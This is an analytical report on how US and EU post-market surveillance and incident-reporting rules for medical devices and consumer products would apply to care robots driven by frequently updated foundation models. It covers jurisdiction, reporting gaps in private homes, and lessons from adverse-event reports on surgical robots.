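# Medical device surveillance as a model for detecting failures in care robots that run on general AI models

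## How medical devices are monitored after sale, and how care robots differ

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety and performance data on a product after it goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it for medical devices, which range from elastic bandages to pacemakers. Its purpose is to let someone act on the findings. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) mentions better labelling, instructions and user training as possible responses, along with removal from the market where appropriate.

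A care robot gives physical, practical or social help to an old, ill or disabled person, at home or in a care facility. Some newer ones run on a general AI model, which is trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In a robot, the model may hold conversations, plan chores or control movement. The maker can replace the model with an over-the-air update, which is sent over a network without anyone visiting the robot or returning it. Medical device surveillance looks like a natural template for catching these robots' failures, because it has been used for decades on products that can injure frail people. But it was developed for products that stay mostly the same once sold, and it is an open question how much of it still works for products that change.

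### What testing before sale misses

Trials before sale are too small to catch rare harms. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Conducted Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2015) examined the 28 high-risk therapeutic devices that first received premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, in 2010 and 2011. The pivotal studies, on which the FDA based its approvals, enrolled a median of 241 patients. If a device seriously injures one patient in 1,000, the chance that a study of 241 people includes at least one such injury is 1 − 0.999^241, or about 21%. For a 95% chance, the study would need about 3,000 people. Even then, a single injury would be weak evidence that the device was at fault, because people who need a high-risk device also come to harm for other reasons. Thirteen of the 30 pivotal studies had no comparison group to help distinguish those harms from ones the device caused.

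The pivotal trials are also short, with a median follow-up of three months for their main measure of effectiveness. A trial of that length cannot detect a wire that cracks after two years of flexing.

Trials also differ from ordinary use. *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* points out that reported results often leave out "training patients", the early patients on whom clinicians learn to use or implant a device. One would expect the most mistakes in these cases.

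Care robots have the same problems, probably in a worse form. A home robot encounters cords, thresholds, pets and visitors in combinations that no test apartment reproduces. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that exhaustive testing is infeasible when tasks and surroundings are open-ended, and that rare but critical failures then account for most of the overall risk. (Researchers usually call general AI models "foundation models".) The people in the tests are also not always the people who will live with the robot. In *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) describe a feeding robot tested with non-disabled adults and a cognitive-stimulation system tested with healthy older people. Few of the studies they reviewed reported a rate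 of failures or near misses. In one that did, a trial of a conversational humanoid for older adults, 47% of the logged user inputs ended in a fallback reply because the software could not interpret them with any confidence.

### Risk classes, routes to market and evidence after sale

The FDA has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and assigned each to one of three classes based on risk, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I devices present minimal potential for harm and class II devices present more, according to the agency's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Class III devices sustain or support life, are implanted, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

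A device's class largely determines what its maker must show before selling it. Most class II devices, and some in class I, go through premarket notification, or 510(k). The maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, in intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance testing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* notes that this does not usually require clinical data. A device can therefore go on sale without a trial in patients, in which case surveillance is the first systematic check of how it performs with them.

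Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must supply valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, of reasonable safety and effectiveness. The De Novo request is for novel devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. A robot that steadies people on their feet would be a plausible candidate for De Novo if the law treats it as a medical device, which depends heavily on what its maker intends it for.

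Some duties continue after a device is sold. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, "general controls" apply to every class of device unless a regulation grants an exemption. They include adverse-event reports, device tracking, and reports of corrections and removals. The agency can add "special controls" for class II devices, such as patient registries and further surveillance.

Several kinds of evidence come out of this system:

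- An adverse-event report tells the FDA about a death or serious injury in which a device may have played a part, or about a malfunction that could lead to one.
- A registry follows everyone who receives a type of device, whether or not anything goes wrong. It therefore supplies the denominator, the amount of use by which one divides a count of failures to get a rate.
- Health records and data sent by the devices themselves can fill in what nobody thought to report.
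- A 522 order, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makes a manufacturer study a device already on sale.
- A recall is a correction or removal of a product that breaks the law or endangers health. It need not involve sending anything back.

All five sources can produce a signal, a pattern suggesting a new or more frequent harm that investigators still have to confirm. Care robots have one more source, tests of the AI model before and after an update, which has no close equivalent for devices without AI.

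### Care robots in 2025 and 2026

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a wheeled robot called Robbie that helps Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a traumatic brain injury, in the apartment he shares with his partner in Durham, New Hampshire. Several times a day, the robot asks Marquis whether he wants to exercise, and when he says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen. The full protocol, which is posted on the apartment wall, also includes reminders to eat lunch, drink water and take medicine, and washing prompts that start only once Marquis has entered the bathroom.

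Robbie is a Stretch 4, which the Californian company Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000. The University of New Hampshire (UNH) programmed it for home care. UNH's *Research Spotlight* (2025) describes a pilot in which five families each have a robot for about six months, and sensors around the home trigger its protocols. Most of what Robbie does for Marquis is therefore scripted. The robot works out by itself where it is and who is in the room, but people wrote the sequence of prompts in advance. A Stretch 4 can also pick up a water bottle and hold it out for someone to drink through a straw, but an engineer was operating the robot that brought a colleague a drink in a demonstration at the university that April.

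Brenda Marquis, who uses a motorized wheelchair and looks after her husband, told O'Brien that she can now leave him with Robbie and go out for groceries. That is a gain for her, but if the robot fails while she is out, her husband, who has dementia, will be the only witness.

Other people drive a Stretch themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, calls it his only means of interacting with his physical environment (Wessling, 2026, *Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger*). The company does not yet regard the machine as a finished assistive product. Its co-founder Charlie Kemp told Wessling that it would probably need another iteration first.

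NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is closer to the kind of robot that should worry a regulator. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025) reports that it costs $20,000, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. 1X advertises that NEO will open doors, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day, and that its abilities will grow "with every software update". For chores NEO does not know, owners can schedule a remote human operator, according to The Robot Report. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. 1X sells NEO as a household robot. It eventually wants NEO to help elderly parents and people with disabilities, but admits that it is still refining those uses, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets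 US Homes in 2026*.

The mixture also varies in hospitals and research projects. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) reports that an Italian hospital has a 1.2-metre robot that can stand in for a doctor working remotely, bring a patient water or guide someone to treatment. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a robot that gave cognitive stimulation therapy to people with dementia in their homes for a week, without a human operator delivering the sessions.

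Qiu and colleagues find that, across the wider literature, general AI models mostly serve as a layer for conversation and reasoning. Developers add this layer to an existing robot and leave its movement controls largely unchanged. Qiu and colleagues also find that much published work relies on simulation or on "Wizard-of-Oz" set-ups, in which a hidden person performs functions that the robot supposedly performs alone. If a robot drops a glass, the cause might be a script, a model or a remote operator, so a failure report that omits who or what was in control is close to useless.

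### The layers of a care robot

The machine can be divided into four layers. The bottom layer is the body and motors. In a Stretch 4, this layer includes a telescoping arm with a gripper, a lift, a three-wheeled base that can roll in any direction, and the cameras and laser sensors that scan the room.

The layer above the body is a conventional safety controller, meaning that engineers wrote its rules and no part of it learned from data. Hello Robot's *Introducing Stretch 4!* describes a control loop that checks 100 times a second that the arm is not about to hit the robot's own body, that the robot is not tipping over, and that the joints have not met unexpected contact. The loop also limits speed according to the robot's pose. Hello Robot's chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, told Wessling that the company is still building this layer and would not call it safety-certified.

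A controller of this kind handles only physics. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A physical safety filter cannot infer that the handover is dangerous in context. A model that reasons about meaning might infer it, but such models are too slow to prevent a collision.

The third layer is a learned movement policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. OpenVLA, one of the examples in Kim and colleagues' review, has seven billion parameters and started out as a model for images and text.

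The general AI model is the top layer. If a user asks for a bottle of water from the kitchen, the model breaks the request into steps, often by choosing from a library of skills such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. It also generates the robot's side of conversations. It may run on a remote server or on a processor inside the robot, which Hello Robot sells as an option. This layer is not always separate from the one below, since in some designs one network both interprets the request and moves the arm.

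A maker can change a robot's body only by visiting the robot or having it returned. The other three layers are software, which the maker can alter overnight. Hello Robot is releasing a software upgrade for its two previous generations of robot along with its new model. 1X (2026) announced an AI update in January 2026 that, by the company's account, lets NEO attempt tasks with objects and in surroundings it has never encountered. The update changed how the robot moves, not just how it converses. A cautious maker might freeze the safety controller and update only the top two layers, but the technology doesn't require this.

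Models on remote servers are the hardest to track. NEO's AI combines OpenAI's models with 1X's own, according to eWeek, and a robot maker that buys a model may not control when the supplier revises it. If the supplier hosts the model, the robot's behaviour can change without the robot receiving any new files. "Version" must therefore mean the exact combination of hardware, software, AI model and settings running in a robot at a given time. Settings are included because, as Qiu and colleagues warn, the behaviour of proprietary models can vary with the prompt and the place of use as well as with the model's version.

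A change to the AI model can also change the strain on the robot's hardware. For example, if a new model has the robot fetch heavier objects, an unchanged gripper may begin to slip, and the data would then show a mechanical fault.

### The fixed-device assumption

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA judges a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay "largely unchanged" for as long as people use it. If a maker needs to change a device after sale, the agency generally requires another submission. However, the maker can make specified changes without one under a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorizes in advance.

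That passage is about review before sale, but surveillance after sale also relies on the device staying the same. If it does, analysts can combine a report from January with one from June as evidence about the same thing, and rare harms become visible only when many reports are combined. When the device has changed between those months, analysts have to decide whether the two reports can still be combined.

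Medical devices also change after sale. Makers switch suppliers, revise components and correct software faults, and surveillance still works. The Congressional Research Service's description allows for such changes with the word "largely". Care robots differ because they change faster, and because a new AI model can alter their behaviour in situations that the maker never thought to list.

Experience with AI-enabled medical devices is of limited help in monitoring care robots, because no authorized device seems to have a conversational general AI model as its top layer. The FDA has authorized roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of June 2026, none of them appeared to use generative AI, which composes text or other output as a chatbot does. The closest product was an application for patients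 from the company RecovryAI. The FDA had given it a "breakthrough" designation in March, which is meant to speed up development and review.

### A robot with a new model every two weeks

We can test the assumption on an imagined home robot that fetches objects, steadies a person who is standing up, gives medication reminders and calls for help. Its maker updates the AI model every two weeks. None of the robots described above does all of this. Steadying is the job furthest from what they do today, but it is close to what people in care say they want. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 115 nursing home workers in South Korea in which the most popular detailed function, at 39.1%, was walking with people and supporting them so that they do not fall. In a parallel survey of 104 people aged 65 and over, 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night, and nearly a third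 worried about a robot touching their body.

The four jobs fail in very different ways. A dropped cup is obvious and usually harmless. If the arm gives way a moment too early, the person may fall, but frail people fall without robots too, so the fall alone does not show that the robot was at fault. A missed medication reminder may leave no trace outside the robot's own logs, and a forgetful owner is unlikely to notice it. A call for help that does not go through may go unnoticed until a visitor finds the person on the floor.

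An update every two weeks means 26 versions a year. A trial of this robot lasting three months, the median for those pivotal device studies, would cover six or seven versions, and updates would have replaced all of them in homes before the results were written up.

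## Which care robots the reporting laws cover

Suppose the imagined robot lets go of someone too early and the person breaks a hip. Whether its maker must tell the FDA depends on whether the robot is a medical device, and in the United States that is determined by what the maker intends the robot for. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as a machine, implant or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Two robots with the same arm and AI model can therefore fall under different laws if their makers advertise them differently.

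### How the intended-use test works

The FDA's regulation on intended use (21 CFR 801.4) refers to the "objective intent" of the company responsible for the label. The agency can infer this intent from advertisements, what salespeople tell customers, the product's design and the circumstances of sale, even if the box carries a disclaimer.

Small differences in the wording of a claim can affect whether the reporting laws cover a product. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document on low-risk products, accepts claims that a product improves general mobility or helps people with impaired mobility take part in recreation. Its examples are sport and beach wheelchairs. A claim that a prosthesis enables amputees to walk is different because it is about restoring a lost function.

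The 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act excludes software for administering a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle with no link to disease, keeping patient records, and transferring or displaying certain data. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis of the advice themselves. These exclusions do little to exempt a care robot, which is more than software and usually takes its instructions from someone who is not a health professional.

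The general wellness policy goes further because it includes hardware. The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness, which includes fitness, sleep, relaxation and mental acuity. A maker may mention a chronic disease only to claim that healthy habits may reduce the risk of it or help people live well with it. A product is not low-risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if it uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also recommends considering whether it already actively regulates products of the same type.

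Products that meet these conditions escape more than review before sale. The FDA does not enforce its adverse-event reporting rules on them either.

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the substantive edits in the January 2026 revision of the policy all concern sensors, especially in wearables, although the FDA presented the revision as guidance on AI. A wristband may now display blood pressure, for example, if the maker validates the values and makes only wellness claims. The revised policy does not directly address AI, and none of its nine worked examples is a robot.

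### Four robots under the test

A powered exoskeleton that enables a paralysed person to walk is clearly a medical device. The FDA has a class II category for such machines, and it ordered one manufacturer, ReWalk, to study its product after sale. A company could sell similar exoskeletons to hikers as fitness equipment, but to benefit from the wellness policy it would have to argue that they are low-risk. That looks difficult when the FDA already regulates this type of machine.

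A robot that lifts patients from a bed to a chair is also a device. FDA regulations put powered patient lifts in class II if they run on mains electricity and in class I if they run on batteries. Being in class I does not by itself qualify a lift for the wellness policy, because the FDA warns that class I devices are not necessarily "low risk" in the policy's sense.

A companion robot that gives medication reminders is harder to classify. If its maker promises only company and relaxation, the robot resembles software that plays soothing music, which the FDA lists as an example of a function that does not make a product a device. But a reminder to take a pill concerns treatment rather than lifestyle, so the wellness policy does not obviously cover it. It probably falls under a separate FDA policy on software, under which the agency generally does not enforce device rules on software that helps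 patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments.

A scripted reminder stays within that limit, but a general AI model may not. If a user who forgot yesterday's pill asks whether to take two today, the model may answer, and the robot would then be giving treatment advice that its maker never advertised. An update can change whether the model answers such questions.

A general household robot that someone buys to help a frail parent is normally not a medical device, because the seller does not intend it for a medical purpose, even if the customer does. NEO's chores are not a wellness use, so it does not need the wellness policy to stay outside device law. But a company that promoted the same robot as a feeding aid for people with quadriplegia would probably be selling a device, because the FDA's class I categories include eating and homemaking aids "intended for medical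 purposes".

The imagined robot combines several of these cases. It is probably a device because it steadies people as they stand up, but fetching a cup does not make it one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the device definition. If one general AI model handles the conversation, the chores and the steadying, it is hard to say where the regulated function ends.

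### What US consumer law requires

A household robot that is not a medical device is normally a consumer product, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates it. JD Supra's *Who Regulates Your Products* quotes the legal definition, which covers articles for consumers to use in or around a home, a school, in recreation "or otherwise". A robot sold only to nursing homes is less clearly a consumer product.

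Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers all have a duty to report. Under CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, the regulation that interprets this duty, a company must inform the commission when it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product:

- breaks a safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the commission has formally relied;
- has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury; or
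- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The company then has 24 hours to report, even if no one has been harmed. If it is unsure whether it must report, it may investigate first, but normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the CPSC presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

The word "defect" is broad enough to cover a robot's failure to act. One of the commission's examples is a garage exhaust fan advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. If the fan stays off, it is defective even if nobody knows the cause, because people rely on it. A robot that does not call for help after a fall seems very similar. The commission also considers who uses a product, such as elderly people, so a weak grip could be more serious in a care robot than in a toy.

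For detecting rare failures, this duty has a weakness that the FDA's does not. The FDA requires reports of individual events, while the CPSC requires a report when a company has grounds to think something is wrong with the product. If ten users fall in ten cities and the maker attributes each fall to frailty, it may never connect them. The CPSC may never hear of them either, although it could later ask what a reasonable company would have noticed.

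The reports are also poorly suited to a machine that changes every two weeks. A full report must include model and serial numbers, the number of units and any changes the company is making to correct the problem. The software or AI model version is not on the list, though staff can ask for more information. The CPSC must keep the reports confidential unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement or publishes a safety finding, or the manufacturer consents. Outside researchers cannot search them as they can the FDA's device reports.

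Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the commission's 2026 budget request would pay for 459 full-time employees, down from about 545 in 2024, to oversee thousands of types of product. For about a year, the commission had only one commissioner. It regained its quorum in September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

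If a relaxation robot is legally a medical device but fits the FDA's wellness policy, its maker may in practice not have to report problems to anyone. The CPSC's authority over consumer products generally excludes medical devices, even those on which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its device rules. The FDA does keep the option of consulting the CPSC about which of them has jurisdiction.

### Duties in the European Union

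Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but its definition of a medical device explicitly includes products meant to compensate for an injury or disability. A robot marketed to disabled people as a replacement for lost arm function could therefore qualify even if the company doesn't claim that it treats them. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents and actively collect data on their products after sale.

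For most other care robots, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), it will require makers of robots with "self-evolving behaviour" to document the machine's foreseeable future states as well as its current abilities. This requirement comes closer to addressing the problem of changing versions than anything in US consumer law, but it covers the maker's predictions rather than what happens in people's homes. The General Product Safety Regulation partly fills this gap for consumer products by requiring makers to notify authorities of serious accidents.

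| EU law | What the maker must report | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most; 10 days for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat | Now |
| Machinery Regulation | A product that presents a risk, immediately | From January 2027 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, without undue delay | Now |
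| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI, generally within 15 days; 10 days for a death | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice, with large exceptions |

As written, the AI Act best fits a robot whose AI model changes. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that would let authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns".

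However, under amendments that took effect in July 2026, these articles cover few care robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The postponement does not include the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. But those articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an AI system in a product high-risk does not apply until that date, so in practice the articles will not cover such systems before then.

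The amendments also moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where only a few articles apply, not including Articles 72 and 73. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover AI that is machinery or a safety component of machinery. The European Union says that AI that only assists users or adds convenience has no safety function, but the definition of a safety component still includes a component whose failure endangers people. A model that plans a robot's chores may therefore be a safety component, because a bad plan could send the robot past someone's wheelchair with a pan of hot oil.

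Robots that are medical devices remain under the AI Act, but its Article 73 will require their makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations, since injuries are reported under the Medical Device Regulation. The companion robot could have the fullest duties, because the Act separately classes emotion recognition as high-risk. A robot designed to infer its user's mood from their face or voice could therefore come under Articles 72 and 73 from 2 December 2027, whether or not it is machinery.

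Under a grace period, a maker that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. A robot with 26 versions a year stays exempt until one of those updates counts as significant, and a maker that divides a large change into many small ones may be able to argue that none of them does.

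### The safety standard for personal care robots

Engineers can find safety requirements for such robots in ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The published edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, but excludes robots that are medical devices.

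A revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the final-draft stage in 2025 but was still awaiting approval in mid-2026. It widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and commercial use. It bases its requirements on the conditions in which robots and people touch, and adds material on functional safety, which concerns whether protective systems work when needed. It still excludes medical and industrial robots.

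A patient-lifting robot would therefore need a different standard from a household robot with a similar arm. ISO 13482 is also not a substitute for surveillance. The 2014 edition covers safe design, protective measures and instructions for users, but a later version of a robot can fail requirements that an earlier version met.

### When another company supplies the AI model

NEO runs partly on OpenAI's models, so a company other than its maker may have caused a failure. Reporting laws mostly apply to the maker of the finished product.

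Under the FDA's reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803), a device's manufacturer is the company that makes or assembles it, or that has another firm build it to the company's specifications. A component supplier counts as a manufacturer only if the component is itself a ready-to-use device. A developer that sells access to a general AI model and makes no medical claims would therefore normally not have to report to the FDA. The robot's maker would have to report the broken hip, even if only the developer could say what had changed in the model.

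US consumer law might cover the model's supplier, because its definition of a consumer product includes a "component part". It is unclear whether a model on a remote server counts as one. Even if it does, the supplier need not report a problem if it knows the robot's maker has adequately informed the CPSC.

The AI Act is more explicit. If a medical device contains high-risk AI and is sold under its manufacturer's name, the manufacturer takes on the duties of the AI's provider. The model's supplier must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information and technical access it needs, and the July 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. These rules, too, do not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

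The Act treats the most capable general AI models as a systemic risk. Article 55 already requires their developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, whatever kind of product the model is in. A fall caused by an ordinary household robot could therefore qualify. But the developer can report only what it knows about, and the robot's maker has the record of the fall.

Liability law gives suppliers another reason to watch for failures. Osborne Clarke explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and that it applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The firm adds that claims may extend to component suppliers and even to companies that trained the algorithm. Lawsuits uncover evidence slowly, and only about failures that somebody already suspects.

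### Whether low-risk robots should stay outside device law

There is a good case for not regulating simple robots. A tablet could play Robbie's videos and give its reminders. If the university had needed FDA authorization first, Brenda Marquis might still be stuck at home, and it isn't obvious that her husband would be any safer. Strict rules could also backfire, because the law depends on what a company claims about its robot. A small company can avoid an expensive review by deleting the word "care" from its website and selling the same robot to the same families.

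The objection to exempting "low risk" products from reporting is that "low risk" is a prediction, and the regulator loses data that could prove it wrong. An exemption is not evidence that a product is safe, as the FDA acknowledges about wellness products. Mary Boyle, then a CPSC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that the commission needed to build its capacity to collect and analyse data on products that use AI.

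Makers of household robots that fall outside device law still have to report to the CPSC, but those reports depend on the company recognizing a possible defect, and they are of little use to anyone outside the commission. The claim that nobody collects failure data on robots outside device law is therefore mostly right about household robots, and entirely right about any wellness robot over which neither the FDA nor the CPSC claims jurisdiction.

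A robot can be exempt from review before sale and still be subject to reporting. Most class I devices go on sale without FDA review, yet their makers must still file adverse-event reports. Congress could apply the same rule to care robots, however their makers describe them. The FDA could not do this alone, because it can regulate a robot only if the robot meets the definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI-enabled devices after deployment, but the request does not cover robots that are not devices.

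## What adverse-event reports revealed about powered devices

Adverse-event reports are the most widely available evidence on devices in use, because nearly every manufacturer must file them. But most reports start with a person who notices a failure and tells somebody, so failures can go unreported. Reports documented thousands of broken and sparking instruments in surgical robots and helped push the FDA to act on infusion pumps. The maker of a widely used line of breathing machines, however, received thousands of complaints that it did not pass on.

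### What the rule requires

According to the FDA, manufacturers and importers have had to report adverse events since December 1984, and a 1990 law extended the requirement to hospitals and other facilities. The details are in Part 803 of the agency's regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury when it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to the harm. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A broken hip would normally qualify. The words "caused or contributed" cover poor design, bad labelling and user error as well as breakdowns, so a robot's maker would still have to report a serious injury that happened because the person grabbed the wrong part of the arm.

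Manufacturers must also report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended, and it is reportable if it would probably play a part in a death or serious injury were it to happen again. If the imagined robot's call for help did not go through, the manufacturer would have to report the failure even if a neighbour happened to arrive in time. A missed medication reminder is less clear, because the risk depends on whether the reminder was for a vitamin or a blood thinner.

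The duties differ according to who learns of the event:

| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | Tells the FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Importer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or other "user facility" | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer | Tells the manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |
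| Distributor | Keeps a record | Keeps a record | Keeps a record | None |
| Patient, relative or individual clinician | May tell the FDA | May tell the FDA | May tell the FDA | None |

The five-day deadline applies when an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or when the FDA has made a written request for such reports.

The manufacturer's 30 days to report an event begin when any of its employees learns of it, so a phone call to customer support is enough to start them. The information can come "from any source", according to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (as of June 2026).

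A company does not have to report a harm if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. This exemption makes sense when a patient wearing a hearing aid dies of cancer. For a robot that steadies frail people, however, it could remove many of the most important reports, because the maker could attribute each fall to the person's frailty. The company must keep its reasoning on file, where FDA inspectors can read it, but the falls would not appear in any public database.

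A manufacturer that reports an event must also investigate it and send a follow-up if it learns something new. It must keep its file on the event for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details before it publishes a report. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, and the company may deny that its device caused the event.

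### Nursing homes must report, but private homes need not

If a robot that is a medical device lets a nursing home resident fall and break a hip, the home must tell the manufacturer within 10 working days of its medical staff learning that the robot may have contributed. If the same thing happens in an apartment, nobody who lives there has to report it. A relative may report it to the FDA by form or telephone, but would first have to suspect the robot and know that reporting is possible.

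The rule partly covers some homes. It counts home health care groups as user facilities if their main purpose is therapeutic care, so a visiting physiotherapist's employer may have to report the fall. An agency that sends someone to cook and clean probably does not have to. The family doctor who later hears about the accident does not have to report it either, because the rule excludes physicians' offices.

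The manufacturer has the same duty to report wherever the device is used, but it cannot report events it has not heard about. This is a particular problem for a robot like Robbie, whose user may be the only witness.

Trained professionals often fail to report too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different groups of surveys, whose results varied very widely, so dividing one by the other would not give a reporting rate. Many events go unreported even in hospitals, which have staff, procedures and a legal duty to report. Households have none of these, so they would probably report even less.

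The FDA has tried to get better reports by working closely with selected institutions. Its MedSun programme, launched in 2002, collects reports from a network of more than 300 clinical facilities (FDA, 2026), which does not include private homes.

### The move from MAUDE to AEMS

For decades, device reports went into MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. Anyone can search it for a product and read what happened, often in some detail, but it is awkward to use for large analyses. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) note in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* that a search covers only the past ten years and returns at most 500 records, and that many of the fields visible in a report are not searchable. The FDA updates the database monthly, and the imagined robot would receive about two new AI models between updates.

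In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to collect reports on drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products in one place. The FDA said AEMS would replace seven databases that together processed about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. The agency promised to publish reports in real time and planned to move device reports to AEMS by the end of May.

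That date slipped. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* gives July 27, 2026 as the date for connecting the manufacturers' electronic reporting channel to AEMS, after a shutdown of almost five days. The FDA does not seem to have announced that the switch took place. On August 18, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. openFDA, the agency's data service, had counts for reports received as late as August 27, so device reports were still reaching the public in some form. The evidence suggests that the move was at least two months late and that MAUDE remained in use for some time after the original deadline.

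Faster publication and better search tools would help detect robot failures, but less than one might expect, because the new system, AEMS, still depends on somebody submitting a report. The FDA cautions that the system contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that nobody has verified the information in them, and that they cannot show how often an event occurs.

### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

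Surgical robots are the best test of what adverse-event reports can show about robots. A surgeon at a console controls the instruments that the robot holds inside the patient. The robot is still closer to a care robot than most devices are, because it is a powered arm that runs on software and works on a human body.

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected every MAUDE report they could find on robotic surgical systems from 2000 to 2013. They searched for the names of devices and manufacturers, then used software to extract the type of surgery, the malfunction and the harm from the written descriptions, and checked the results by hand. The search found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of them.

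The reports were detailed enough to show how the machines failed:

- In 1,557 reports, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. The surgical team usually had to stop and search for them.
- In 1,111, instruments sparked or charred, or their protective covers had burns or holes. Nearly 193 of these reports involved injuries, such as burnt tissue.
- In 1,078, instruments operated in a way nobody intended, for example by moving uncontrollably or switching on or off. These included 52 injuries and two deaths.
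- System errors and loss of video made up only 7.4% of all reports, but they accounted for most of the cases in which surgeons gave up on the robot and finished the operation another way.

An engineer could use this list to trace burns to the insulation and falling fragments to the strength of the instruments. System errors can matter even when they injure nobody directly, because they leave the team in the middle of an operation without the machine they had planned to use. A care robot that freezes while someone is halfway out of a chair would create the same kind of problem, and nobody would be there to take over.

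The reports were much less useful for explaining deaths, because most descriptions of a death gave little or no information about its cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues' review of reports from before 2013 attributed about a third of the deaths to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to operator mistakes. Almost half of all reports did not name the type of operation.

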